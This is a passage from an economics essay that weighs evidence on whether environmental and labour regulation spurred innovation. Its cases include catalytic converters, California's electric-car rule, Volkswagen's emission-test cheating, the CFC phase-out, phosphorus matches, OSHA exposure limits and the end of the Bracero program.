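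Much of the technology came from outside the car companies. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, credits the converter to Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car supply industry. Engelhard, Corning and W.R. Grace were also among the leading patent holders. Strict limits created a market for these firms, so their interests were opposed to those of the car makers. The limits were performance standards, which let car makers try different designs. Ford used a converter with a single solid core, General Motors used one filled with pellets, and Honda redesigned its engine to meet the interim limits.

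The idea of cleaning exhaust with a catalyst was familiar before Congress acted, and Heinen was already arguing against "catalytic afterburners" in 1969. But the industry lacked a version that would last for years in an ordinary car at a price buyers would pay, and developing one took a good deal of invention. In 1990 the EPA estimated that the equipment for a 90 per cent cut added about $746 to the cost of a car. Buyers presumably paid much of that, while everyone benefited from the cleaner air.

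### Did the law cause the inventions?

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, tested whether emission rules from 1970 to 1998 led firms to invent more. They searched patent abstracts for combinations of seven words, such as "exhausts" and "catalysts", and also searched the relevant patent classes. Classes alone would have been misleading, because the same class can include catalysts for power stations and for cars. They then read the abstracts and discarded patents unrelated to cars. This left 2,098 patents, dated by when they were filed, according to the 2007 working paper.

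Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s and declined from the middle of the decade. It stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, then rose again as California and Congress tightened the limits. To test the link between strictness and patenting, the researchers measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car and controlled for total car patents. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two most demanding laws. This held for car makers and suppliers analysed separately. Suppliers held slightly more than half the patents. Between 1978 and 1981, after Congress had postponed the limits, the relationship was weakly negative, but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for permanent differences between firms.

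The timing fits the view that the law caused the inventions, but the regression adds less support than it seems to. The cost of equipment varies only from year to year, so each four-year period provides about four different values. The working paper also assumes that the cost did not change from 1970 to 1972, so the estimate for the early 1970s rests on very little variation. And every firm selling cars in America faced the same law, so the study has no unregulated group. The sequence of events is stronger evidence. Patents surged around two strict laws, with a lull when Congress let up. Public concern about smog could have contributed to both the laws and the patents, but it would not explain the lull as easily.

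The study also found that American firms briefly became more inventive than their foreign rivals in the early 1970s, as the Porter hypothesis would predict. But this result is fragile. In the working paper, the effect is only marginally significant after controlling for foreign patents, and it disappears when the cost is averaged over three years.

Like most patent counts, this one misses the quality of inventions and any work kept secret. It is also a poor guide to how widely the technology was used, since patenting was low in 1981, just when three-way catalysts were spreading. Most importantly for redirection, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether research on emissions came at the expense of other research. The 2,098 patents don't show whether the law added to the industry's inventive effort or moved engineers from engines to exhausts.

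Airbags are a useful comparison because the same companies faced a technology-forcing safety rule at the same time. In 1970 the federal safety agency ordered them to protect front-seat passengers automatically in a crash by July 1973. The companies opposed both rules, but the safety programme stalled and repeatedly changed course. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the outcome depends heavily on how agencies implement such rules. The safety agency could postpone its own standard, whereas a long delay to the emission limits required an act of Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation leaves out how difficult the technology was and how closely car makers had to work with suppliers to develop it. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but airbags show that a demanding standard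 is not enough by itself.

### California's Zero Emission Vehicle rule

In 1990 California went further with its Zero Emission Vehicle rule, which required the largest car makers to ensure that a share of the cars they sold in the state produced no exhaust emissions. The share was 2 per cent in 1998, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. Car makers could choose the method, but only battery-electric cars were anywhere near ready, so the rule worked almost like a design standard.

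Hart calls the rule "a good example of overreach". Car makers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price, and the state scaled the rule back. Hart says it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development, because firms that see no affordable way to comply don't respond by inventing. In 1970, by contrast, engineers had a candidate device they could attach to existing cars, whereas an electric car replaces the engine, which is what car makers know best.

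Lee and colleagues view the rule favourably, as a case where regulation brought a radical new technology to market against the industry's interests. They rely on a 1994 article by Schot, Hoogma and Elzen, published four years before the first sales requirement was due. The article can therefore show that firms had started development programmes, but not what came of them. A fuller version of this argument is that the programmes trained engineers and kept work on electric cars going until batteries improved, which helped start today's electric car industry.

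Worldwide patents are consistent with the second reading but don't establish it. Aghion and colleagues found that patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles were few until 1992 and grew by about 23 per cent a year after 1995. Other developments in those years may also have contributed to the growth. Toyota developed the hybrid Prius, which it launched in 1997, and batteries improved partly because makers of portable electronics wanted better ones.

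Better evidence could separate the two readings. If the rule mattered, car makers that depended heavily on Californian sales in 1990 should have increased their electric-vehicle patents more than those that sold little there, and should have cut back when the state relaxed the rule. If those early programmes helped to start the later industry, electric-car patents from the 2010s should cite them unusually often, and engineers who worked on them should have joined the later firms. The rule also lets companies that exceed their required electric-car sales sell credits to those that fall short, so company accounts would show how much money it moved to newcomers. If none of this appeared, Hart's reading would be right about the long run as well.

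The evidence for overreach in the 1990s is currently the stronger of the two, since the state did retreat. But a rule can miss its own deadlines and still prompt research that produces useful results later, and Hart's evidence on the first decade doesn't rule that out.

### Engineering for the test

Regulators need a test to enforce a performance standard, and a firm can design its product to pass the test without meeting the standard in normal use. On 18 September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on federal emission tests for many of its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected the official test and ran the nitrogen oxide controls properly only during it. On the road the software overrode the controls because they made the cars less powerful or less economical, which harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. Johnson sees this as a decision to put customers' preferences above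 the legal limit.

Gessner (2025), in *Shifting Gears*, notes that the problem later proved to be common among car makers and to affect European approval tests too. The electronic controls that had made the three-way catalyst possible in petrol cars also made it easy to cheat by detecting laboratory tests, which would have been impossible with a purely mechanical engine.

A firm gains by cheating when detection is unlikely. If the regulator only repeats the same laboratory test, the chance of detection is close to zero, and even a heavy fine would deter few firms. Unannounced measurements on ordinary roads make detection more likely, and independent researchers first exposed Volkswagen's cars with measurements of this kind.

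Firms can also exploit a test without breaking the law. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) cites research showing that car makers in the EU made their cars perform better in the laboratory than on the road. It also cites a study of Japan, where heavier cars faced looser fuel-economy standards, so manufacturers made their cars heavier, which raised fuel use.

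Anyone who measured success by official test results would have missed all of this. Patent counts would not have helped, because a manufacturer can patent a good nitrogen oxide filter and then switch it off.

### How suppliers responded after the scandal

The scandal also let Gessner study a different rule, the EU's limit on carbon dioxide from new cars. The limit applies to the average emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells, and it was due to fall from 130 grams per kilometre in 2015 to 95 in 2020. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars on average, so many manufacturers had relied on them to meet the limit. After the scandal, buyers turned away from diesel, and its market share among the manufacturers studied fell from more than 50 per cent in 2014 to 34 per cent in 2019. This made the same limit harder to meet for manufacturers that depended on diesel.

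If a hypothetical manufacturer's diesels emit 115 grams and its other cars 125, a fall in the diesel share from 50 to 34 per cent raises its average from 120 to 121.6 grams. Gessner measures strictness as the ratio of a manufacturer's average to the 2020 target. In this example, that ratio rises by about 1.7 percentage points, from 126.3 to 128 per cent.

Gessner then compared suppliers that had been tied to diesel-dependent manufacturers before 2015 with suppliers that had not. A supplier exposed to a one-point increase in strictness applied for about 11 per cent more patents on low- and zero-emission technology in the following year, or 1.3 more patents for the average supplier. The increase came from suppliers that already had expertise in the field. Patents on combustion engines did not change significantly. Manufacturers under more pressure also became more likely to start buying from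 suppliers with expertise in emission-reducing technology.

This is stronger evidence of causation than the study of the 1970 law, because suppliers faced different pressure under the same rule in the same years. The main doubt is whether the scandal gave suppliers a reason to develop electric parts even without the EU's carbon dioxide limit, because their customers were abandoning diesel. Gessner rules out several other explanations, including damage to suppliers' finances, changes in fuel prices and growth in the electric car market unrelated to the limit. A general loss of faith in diesel is harder to rule out, since it would have affected diesel-dependent manufacturers most. When Gessner compares five-year periods and also accounts for suppliers' earlier clean technology patents, the estimate stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant.

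### Would a fuel tax have worked better?

The best-known estimates of how car inventors respond to fuel prices come from a study by Aghion and colleagues, published in full in 2016, which compared firms that faced different prices because national fuel taxes differ. The study calculated an average fuel price for each firm, weighting each country by the number of patents the firm had taken out there before 1986 and by the size of the country's economy. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices would count twice as much as German ones, before the adjustment for size.

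In the study, a 10 per cent higher fuel price went with about 10 per cent more clean patents (an elasticity of 0.97) and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones (an elasticity of −0.565). The dirty group includes inventions that make combustion engines more economical. The elasticity was about 0.28 for patents on these inventions and −0.83 for the other dirty patents. Inventors thus moved away from ordinary combustion engines, mainly towards alternatives to combustion.

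These elasticities can also be used to estimate how redirection affected the total number of patents. In the 1980s inventors filed about 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. At that ratio, a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price adds 1 clean patent and removes between 5 and 6 dirty ones, so the total falls from 110 to about 105. By 2005 the ratio was 60 to 100, and the same price rise adds about 6 and removes about 6, leaving the total at 160. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply average elasticities for 1986–2005 to particular years. But they suggest that pushing inventors towards a young field can reduce patenting at first, because the percentage gain applies to far fewer patents than the percentage loss.

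Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect of emission standards on clean patents, which seems to conflict with the history of the converter. They scored each country's limits on tailpipe pollutants from 0 to 5. A car maker can meet most such limits with a better converter, and the study did not count converter patents as clean, so the result is probably weak evidence about standards in general.

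Rozendaal and Vollebergh studied fuel-economy and carbon dioxide standards from 2000 to 2016. They measured how strict a standard was by dividing the improvement the average manufacturer still had to make by the years left before the deadline. A fleet at 130 grams with five years to reach 95, for example, has to improve by 7 grams a year, while a fleet already at the target faces no pressure. By this measure, stricter standards led to more patents on electric and hydrogen cars. Fuel taxes also contributed, but their effect was weaker and less consistent. Earlier studies had found that standards had no effect on green car patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute this partly to those studies using the level of the standard, and partly to the standards of those years, which required no improvement from the average firm.

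They also found no evidence that standards or fuel taxes reduced patents on combustion engines, although higher pre-tax fuel prices did. For the period they studied, standards seem to have added clean research without visibly reducing research on combustion engines. The engineers who did the added research could have come from another field that neither study counted.

This comparison cannot show which instrument is better, because the studies cover different years and measure strictness in different units. A manufacturer can often meet a mild standard by selling more small cars, reducing engine power or adopting existing technology. Rozendaal and Vollebergh argue that firms will pay for research on something as far from existing technology as an electric car only when these cheaper responses are not enough. A government that wants a standard to produce new technology must therefore make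 it too strict for existing methods to meet, which also makes firms more likely to fight the rule or cheat on the test.

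## Did banning ozone-destroying chemicals produce the substitutes?

In 1928 researchers at General Motors identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe alternative to the refrigerator gases of the time, which could poison people or catch fire. CFCs were cheap and stable, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

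The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1987, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production for all uses. Little research on substitutes followed the spray-can ban, but a great deal followed the treaty.

### The spray-can ban of 1978

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and the ban cut the amount used in them by about 95 per cent, according to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). Firms could easily comply by filling the cans with propane or isobutane, or by selling a pump or a roll-on instead. SC Johnson, a household products maker that dropped CFCs in 1975, reports that these gases were among the cheapest available and that the switch saved it millions of dollars. This is the kind of overlooked saving Porter had in mind, although worried customers prompted it rather than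 regulators. CFC releases from spray cans had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), so the ban mostly completed a change that was under way.

Dugoua found few patents or scientific articles on CFC substitutes in these years. The count would have missed some innovations, such as a better spray pump, because the 14 molecules in the study were candidates for refrigeration, foam and solvents. But firms that already had a cheap alternative had little reason to invent another.

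The ban also did not cover other uses. CFC use grew in refrigeration, foam and solvents, and by 1985 the United States was using more than it had before 1974. European firms kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

### What the Montreal Protocol required

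The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required rich countries to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The limits applied to each country's total, with the tonnage of each CFC weighted by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could keep more of one CFC by giving up more of another. The American government divided its total among producers and importers as tradable allowances, and taxed CFC sales from 1990. In the terms of the Porter debate, the rule set a strict total but allowed flexibility in how to meet it.

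Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out to attract CFC producers would therefore have lost its best customers. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten extra years to comply, which left some room for producers to relocate.

The members then tightened the schedule twice. In London in 1990 they brought the 50 per cent cut forward to 1995 and agreed to end CFC production by 2000 (United Nations Environment Programme, *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting*, 1990). In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the end date to 1996, except for essential uses.

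### How much did research increase?

In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Dugoua estimated that patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent using difference-in-differences, but only about 135 per cent using synthetic control. For the larger figure, Dugoua compared the average substitute with 28 hazardous air pollutants whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute gained 21 patents a year relative to that group, from a starting point of 5.4. That makes 294 extra patents a year across the 14 molecules, but nearly 40 per cent of the patents name more than one of the molecules and are counted once for each. For the synthetic control, Dugoua treated the 14 molecules as one and counted every patent once, which gave 84 extra patents a year.

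Double counting raises the percentage only if patents named more molecules each after the treaty than before it. Suppose 10 patents a year name one molecule each before the treaty, and 20 a year name three each after it. Patents double, but mentions rise sixfold. Something like this probably happened, since the inventor of a new lubricant or foam would want to name every refrigerant or gas it might work with. The two methods also use different comparison chemicals, which may explain part of the gap.

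The 135 per cent is therefore the better estimate of the extra invention. That is still a large effect, but it is small relative to the price rise of 500 to 1,000 per cent that a 1983 study estimated would follow a cap on CFC production. On that basis, Dugoua calculates that patents rose by 0.14 to 0.27 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price, compared with almost 1 per cent in the study of clean cars by Aghion and colleagues. Price rises this large are hard to compare with a modest rise in fuel prices, but the figures suggest that a very severe restriction need not produce a proportionally large response.

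Both estimates would be too high if chemists had left the comparison field to work on substitutes. Dugoua checked for this and found that 75 per cent of the organisations that patented on substitutes had never patented on the comparison chemicals. That is reassuring, but the other 25 per cent include Dow, BASF and 3M, which file many patents. The check also can't show whether chemists moved to substitutes from a third field.

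Patents on the 14 molecules cover only part of what replaced CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that only about 15 per cent of the former uses of ozone-destroying chemicals switched to related fluorinated chemicals. In the rest, users adopted a different technology, contained the chemical or did without the product. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning. Dugoua's count would miss these inventions unless the patents mentioned one of the 14 molecules. Andersen and several co-authors helped run the ozone programme, so they are not neutral about its success. But Maxwell and Briscoe also describe the change in electronics, through which the chemical company DuPont lost the most profitable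 part of its remaining CFC business.

### Were the substitutes ready and waiting?

Some writers credit industry more than the treaty. Sunstein (2011), a legal scholar, writes that American companies were at the forefront of the innovation that led to substitutes. Others have suggested that firms already had the substitutes and kept them secret.

Maxwell and Briscoe provide the most detailed evidence on what industry knew. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and in the early 1980s it stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. CFCs had become a low-margin product by then, and the company expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10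 times the price, with few competitors, but it needed governments to create that market.

DuPont's European rivals suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough. Dugoua tested this by counting patents by month. A firm that had already finished an invention should have rushed to patent it after the treaty was signed in September 1987, before a competitor did. Instead, applications rose gradually, and the increase was not statistically significant until 1989. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because firms had to test the new chemicals with their customers. DuPont and Allied, another American producer, probably did have a head start, because some of the patents they applied for within weeks of the treaty were heavily cited by later inventors. But 87 per cent of the 566 firms that filed patents on substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and they filed 43 per cent of the patents.

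Chemists already knew of molecules that might replace CFCs. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives a compound called HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Patents on such molecules go back to the 1930s, so Dugoua calls them new to the industry rather than new to the world. But firms did not know how to make most of them cheaply in bulk, whether they were safe to breathe, or which machines and lubricants would work with them. In March 1988, company officials still said alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, which car makers later chose for air conditioning, rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. The catalytic converter had similarly been a familiar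 idea that nobody had yet made practical.

Dugoua's findings are convincing evidence against the claim that firms already had finished substitutes, but they are compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's account of DuPont. DuPont resembles the firm in the two-product example, which knows about product B but prefers A. That example considered only one firm, so the ban did not raise B's revenue. The treaty bound every major producer, so customers could no longer buy cheap CFCs from a competitor, and a substitute that had been too expensive to sell became profitable. An industry-wide ban can therefore make a firm's second choice more profitable as well as push the firm toward it.

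DuPont's head start also helped to get the treaty signed. If governments tend to ban a product when a substitute looks within reach, the response to this ban is weak evidence of what would happen after a ban on a product with no likely substitute. But Dugoua cites an account by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, in which the outcome was uncertain until the end and depended partly on President Reagan overruling his own administration.

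Consumer pressure could also have driven the research, since pictures of the ozone hole over Antarctica alarmed the public. Dugoua found that firms proposed six of the 14 molecules only for uses that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these six also rose sharply after 1987, so consumers were probably not the main cause. Pressure from voters is harder to rule out, because public alarm also gave firms reason to expect stricter rules.

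The producers did well at first. The EPA expected the five American CFC makers to gain about $7 billion from the shortages the treaty would create, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Their customers paid higher prices, but CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they could not compete in the market for the new chemicals.

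### Starting with a modest target

Economists had a pessimistic explanation for the treaty's success. In a 1994 model by Scott Barrett, many countries join an environmental agreement only when cutting pollution is so cheap that they would have done it anyway. Dugoua replies that the cost depends on what earlier rules have made firms learn. Suppose that in 1987 eliminating the second half of CFC use would have cost 100, and governments were willing to pay 80. They would have agreed to eliminate only the first half. If research to meet that target then lowered the cost of the second half to 60, they could have agreed to a full ban a few years later.

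The treaty made it easy to tighten the limits. Members had to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A two-thirds majority could impose deeper cuts on all members if it accounted for at least half of their total consumption of the chemicals.

The history fits this argument but does not prove it, because the benefits of a ban were rising while its cost fell. The EPA attributes the decisions of 1990 and 1992 to new measurements showing that ozone was disappearing faster than scientists had thought. Once DuPont had invested in substitutes, it also had an interest in a faster schedule, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up. There is some direct evidence that costs fell, since by early 1993 American production was more than 40 per cent below the treaty's limits, though the tax on CFCs contributed to this.

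Firms may meet a modest target without inventing anything, and CFC users did have cheaper options, such as recycling and plugging leaks. The treaty probably led to research anyway because firms did not expect the limit to stay at 50 per cent. The treaty's preamble gave the elimination of these substances as its "ultimate objective". Firms had dropped the same research in the early 1980s, when they expected no further rules.

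Congress had moved the car limits in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that CFC producers were the companies best placed to make the substitutes, whereas car makers had to buy much of the equipment they needed from outside suppliers.

### When the replacement also does harm

CFCs are a case of regrettable substitution, since they replaced dangerous refrigerants and turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Some of their own replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) such as HCFC-22, also contain chlorine and damage ozone, though much less. HCFC-123, for example, has less than 2 per cent of the ozone-destroying potential of CFC-12. DuPont planned to use HCFCs to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs. The EPA still judged that HCFCs posed a significant threat to ozone, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1992 to phase them out as well. They sped up the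 schedule in 2007, according to the EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. This was known by 1997, when Maxwell and Briscoe reported that some car executives worried about it. Andersen and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Guus Velders and co-authors with persuading governments to act. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to reduce their use of HFCs.

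All 14 molecules in Dugoua's study are HCFCs or HFCs, so the treaty that encouraged firms to develop them now restricts them all. Replacing CFCs with these chemicals was still an improvement, because CFCs also warm the climate. By the figures Andersen and colleagues use, a kilogram of HCFC-22 warms the climate about 1,750 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of CFC-12 about 10,200 times as much. Replacing CFC-12 with HCFC-22 therefore cuts warming by about 83 per cent per kilogram. The switch is regrettable only compared with alternatives that neither deplete ozone nor warm the climate.

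In 1990 Congress set up a programme to screen the replacements. The EPA reviews each proposed substitute for its effects on health and the environment, but it can reject one only if a less harmful alternative is already available. A harmful substitute can therefore pass if nobody has developed a better one.

Stricter screening can also deter investment in substitutes. DuPont told Congress that even the possibility of regulating HCFCs would discourage investment in them, and that users might then keep their CFCs for longer. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force, since a firm will not build a factory for a product it expects to be banned. Congress compromised by allowing HCFCs until 2030, which gave firms decades to recover their investment and develop something better. Less than three years later, the EPA proposed ending some of them by 2003, according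 to its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

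## Have labour laws pushed employers towards new technology?

Some labour laws restrict dangerous substances, as the treaty on CFCs did, but they protect the factory's own workers rather than people far away. Other labour laws make it harder or more expensive to hire or dismiss people. In theory, the first kind should steer employers towards safer methods and the second towards machines.

### White phosphorus in matches

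Many nineteenth-century matches had white phosphorus tips, and the fumes slowly destroyed the jawbones of some of the workers who made them. Victims of "phossy jaw" lost their teeth, then pieces of dead bone, and some died of infection.

European governments first tried to make work with phosphorus safer. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) lists their rules, which included a cap on the phosphorus content of matches, ventilation, separate workrooms, dental inspections, job rotation and mouthwash. Workers still fell ill. Sweden had strict rules from 1870, yet its phosphorus-match factories, with about 1,100 workers, had 27 cases of necrosis between 1901 and 1905. Denmark banned white phosphorus in matches in 1874. Before that, two Danish hospitals had treated 11 cases in five years. A British inquiry in 1899 reported no known cases since the ban.

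In 1906, seven countries signed a treaty at Berne banning the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. The United States did not sign, and American investigators then visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found more than 150 cases of phossy jaw, four of them fatal. In 1912 Congress passed a tax of 2 cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches made after 1 July 1913. It banned imports from the same date and exports a year later, so firms could not avoid the tax by moving production abroad or making matches for export. The tax was high enough to end production, according to *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996).

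The tax worked like a ban, but it did not require firms to invent anything, because a safe match made with another compound, phosphorus sesquisulphide, was already available. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent and let its competitors use it. Had Diamond refused, most firms would have had no substitute, and the tax might have left Diamond with a near-monopoly. The law therefore led firms to adopt an existing technology, and Diamond's cooperation let them do so without much disruption.

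Ward's study of fireworks helps explain why a firm may not switch to a safer product on its own. The 1912 Act covered only matches, and three factories still used white phosphorus in a popular children's firework. In 1925, 71 people worked with it there. The factories had recorded 14 definite cases of the disease, two of them fatal. One manufacturer told the government it wanted to stop using white phosphorus but felt "compelled to continue" until its competitors stopped too, and it asked for a federal ban. DuPont later supported limits on CFCs for a similar reason.

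### Limits on what workers breathe

In 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on workers' exposure to harmful substances. These limits are performance standards, though OSHA may require firms to meet them with better equipment rather than face masks. Before adopting a limit, OSHA has to estimate the cost and show that firms can meet it.

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared forecasts for eight OSHA standards with what happened. The amounts below are in dollars of different years, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column.

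| Standard | Forecast cost | Actual cost | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Sealed leaks, improved ventilation and reactors, introduced a new process |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Modernised their mills |
| Lead, 1978 (recycling smelters) | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994 | Relied on respirators and hygiene, and mostly missed the limit |
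| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Fitted exhausts to sterilisers |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (metal foundries) | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Switched to resins containing less of it |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Unknown | Removed dust more often |
| Power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year, with savings of $182 million | Almost nothing | Hardly used the newly permitted technology |
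| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million | Installed fewer new systems because fewer towers were built |

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. After doctors linked it to a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. Industry representatives and OSHA's consultant argued that this was infeasible. The consultant submitted a billion-dollar forecast after the public hearings, so it had received little scrutiny. Firms met the limit within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed them seven years. They achieved most of the reduction by methods OSHA had expected, but within a year a company was also selling a new "stripping" process that improved PVC production and lowered exposure.

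OSHA cut the limit on cotton dust, which causes a crippling lung disease, from 1,000 to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn-making and set looser limits for later stages. It based its forecast on mills adding covers and ventilation to their old machines. Many mills instead rebuilt or replaced the machines, because foreign competitors were undercutting them and modern equipment was faster, produced better cloth and gave off less dust.

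The Office of Technology Assessment credits both the rule and foreign competition for this modernisation, but it had no comparison group that could separate their effects, so it is hard to say how much the rule caused. If a mill would have bought a machine for 100 in four years' time and the rule makes it buy now, the earlier purchase costs it about 32 in today's money at an interest rate of 10 per cent, less whatever the machine earns in the meantime. That cost seems low partly because foreign competition had already given the mill a reason to buy, which also means the rule deserves credit only for the earlier date.

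OSHA expected foundries to install more ventilation, but most chose low-formaldehyde resins already on sale, which suppliers went on to improve and sell abroad. Existing technology can also limit how strict a standard is. OSHA set the ethylene oxide limit at 1 part per million because instruments could not reliably measure much lower concentrations, although it acknowledged that a significant risk remained. Government scientists and others solved that measurement problem within about three years. Some hospitals had already gone well below the limit, partly because managers feared lawsuits.

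The lead rule went badly. It cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and OSHA gave smelters that recycle old batteries five years to comply because it expected new smelting methods to be ready soon. The only American smelter to use one of these methods went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the other method was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s. The price of lead also fell sharply, while environmental rules added to the smelters' costs. In 1994 most plants still exceeded the old limit of 200. Their low spending was therefore a sign that they had not complied, and anyone who compared only forecast and actual costs would have thought the rule was cheap.

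The power press rule failed in a different way. OSHA wanted to permit an electronic sensor that starts the press when the operator's hands are clear, which had raised productivity and improved safety in Western Europe. But OSHA required an independent organisation to certify each installation, and nobody wanted the work because the risk of lawsuits was high and the likely profit small, so the permission was almost useless.

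Industry representatives warned of unworkable burdens in six of the eight cases, and the Office of Technology Assessment found them wrong in all but the lead case. That is good evidence for discounting such warnings, especially as the sample included unusually many standards that people had expected to be costly. The evidence about OSHA's own forecasts is harder to interpret. OSHA has to persuade judges that firms can comply, so it usually assumes they will use proven equipment, even if something cheaper may turn up, and its cost forecasts should therefore be too high on average. Spending less than forecast also doesn't show that firms profited from a rule, as the strong version of the Porter hypothesis would require. The cotton mills still spent more than $80 million a year on theirs.

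### When farms lost their Mexican workers

The end of the Bracero program in December 1964 removed a source of labour but did not ban any machine or chemical. Farmers had hired Mexican workers under the program since 1942, and by the time it ended these workers made up about 11 per cent of seasonal farm labour. President Kennedy and others had argued that the program held down the wages of American farm workers, so the main aim of ending it was to raise their pay and employment.

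San compared 16 crops in which foreign workers had made up between 2 per cent (tobacco) and 55 per cent (lettuce) of seasonal labour. Between 1948 and 1985, American inventors obtained 2,563 patents on harvesting and mowing that mentioned at least one of these crops. After 1964, patents on a crop rose by about 3.3 per cent for each percentage point of its seasonal labour that had been foreign. If two otherwise similar crops were 10 points apart, the more dependent one would therefore have gained about 39 per cent more patents. When San weighted patents by citations, the effect fell to 2.3 per cent a point.

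Patenting rose within a few years and stayed high for at least 15 years. The quick start suggests that some machines were nearly ready, while the long duration is hard to explain unless inventors also developed new ones. The increase was concentrated in the work that used the most labour. Harvesting took about half of all the hours needed to grow a crop, and harvesting patents rose strongly, while patents on working the soil did not.

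The main threat to this result is that crops with many Mexican workers might have been about to mechanise anyway. However, San found that the crops' patent trends did not differ before 1965. The effect was also slightly larger when San predicted each crop's dependence on Mexican workers from how close to Mexico it grew and how many people of Mexican origin had lived there in 1940. Although sixteen crops are a small sample, the study is some of the best evidence that a change in the law redirected invention, because the crops faced the same law at the same time but lost very different numbers of workers. Patents on the least affected crops barely changed, so inventors do not seem to have neglected them.

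American farm workers gained nothing measurable. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) used records of where the Mexican workers had been employed to compare states that had depended on them heavily, slightly or not at all. In a simple model, losing 30 per cent of seasonal workers should raise farm wages by about 12 per cent if farmers cannot change how they work, or by about 3 per cent if they can only buy more of their existing equipment. But after 1964, wages grew more slowly in the states that had employed Mexican workers than in those that had not, and employment of American seasonal workers did not rise. The results were similar when states that had never used the program were left out. The study also found little sign that farmers had replaced the lost workers with unauthorised migrants.

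Clemens and colleagues think that farmers adopted machines where suitable ones existed and otherwise grew less. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled a worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few farmers had bought one. Californian growers adopted it rapidly after 1964, while growers in Ohio, who had not depended on the bracero program, did not. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops. Production of most of these fell in the affected states relative to others, and the decline lasted.

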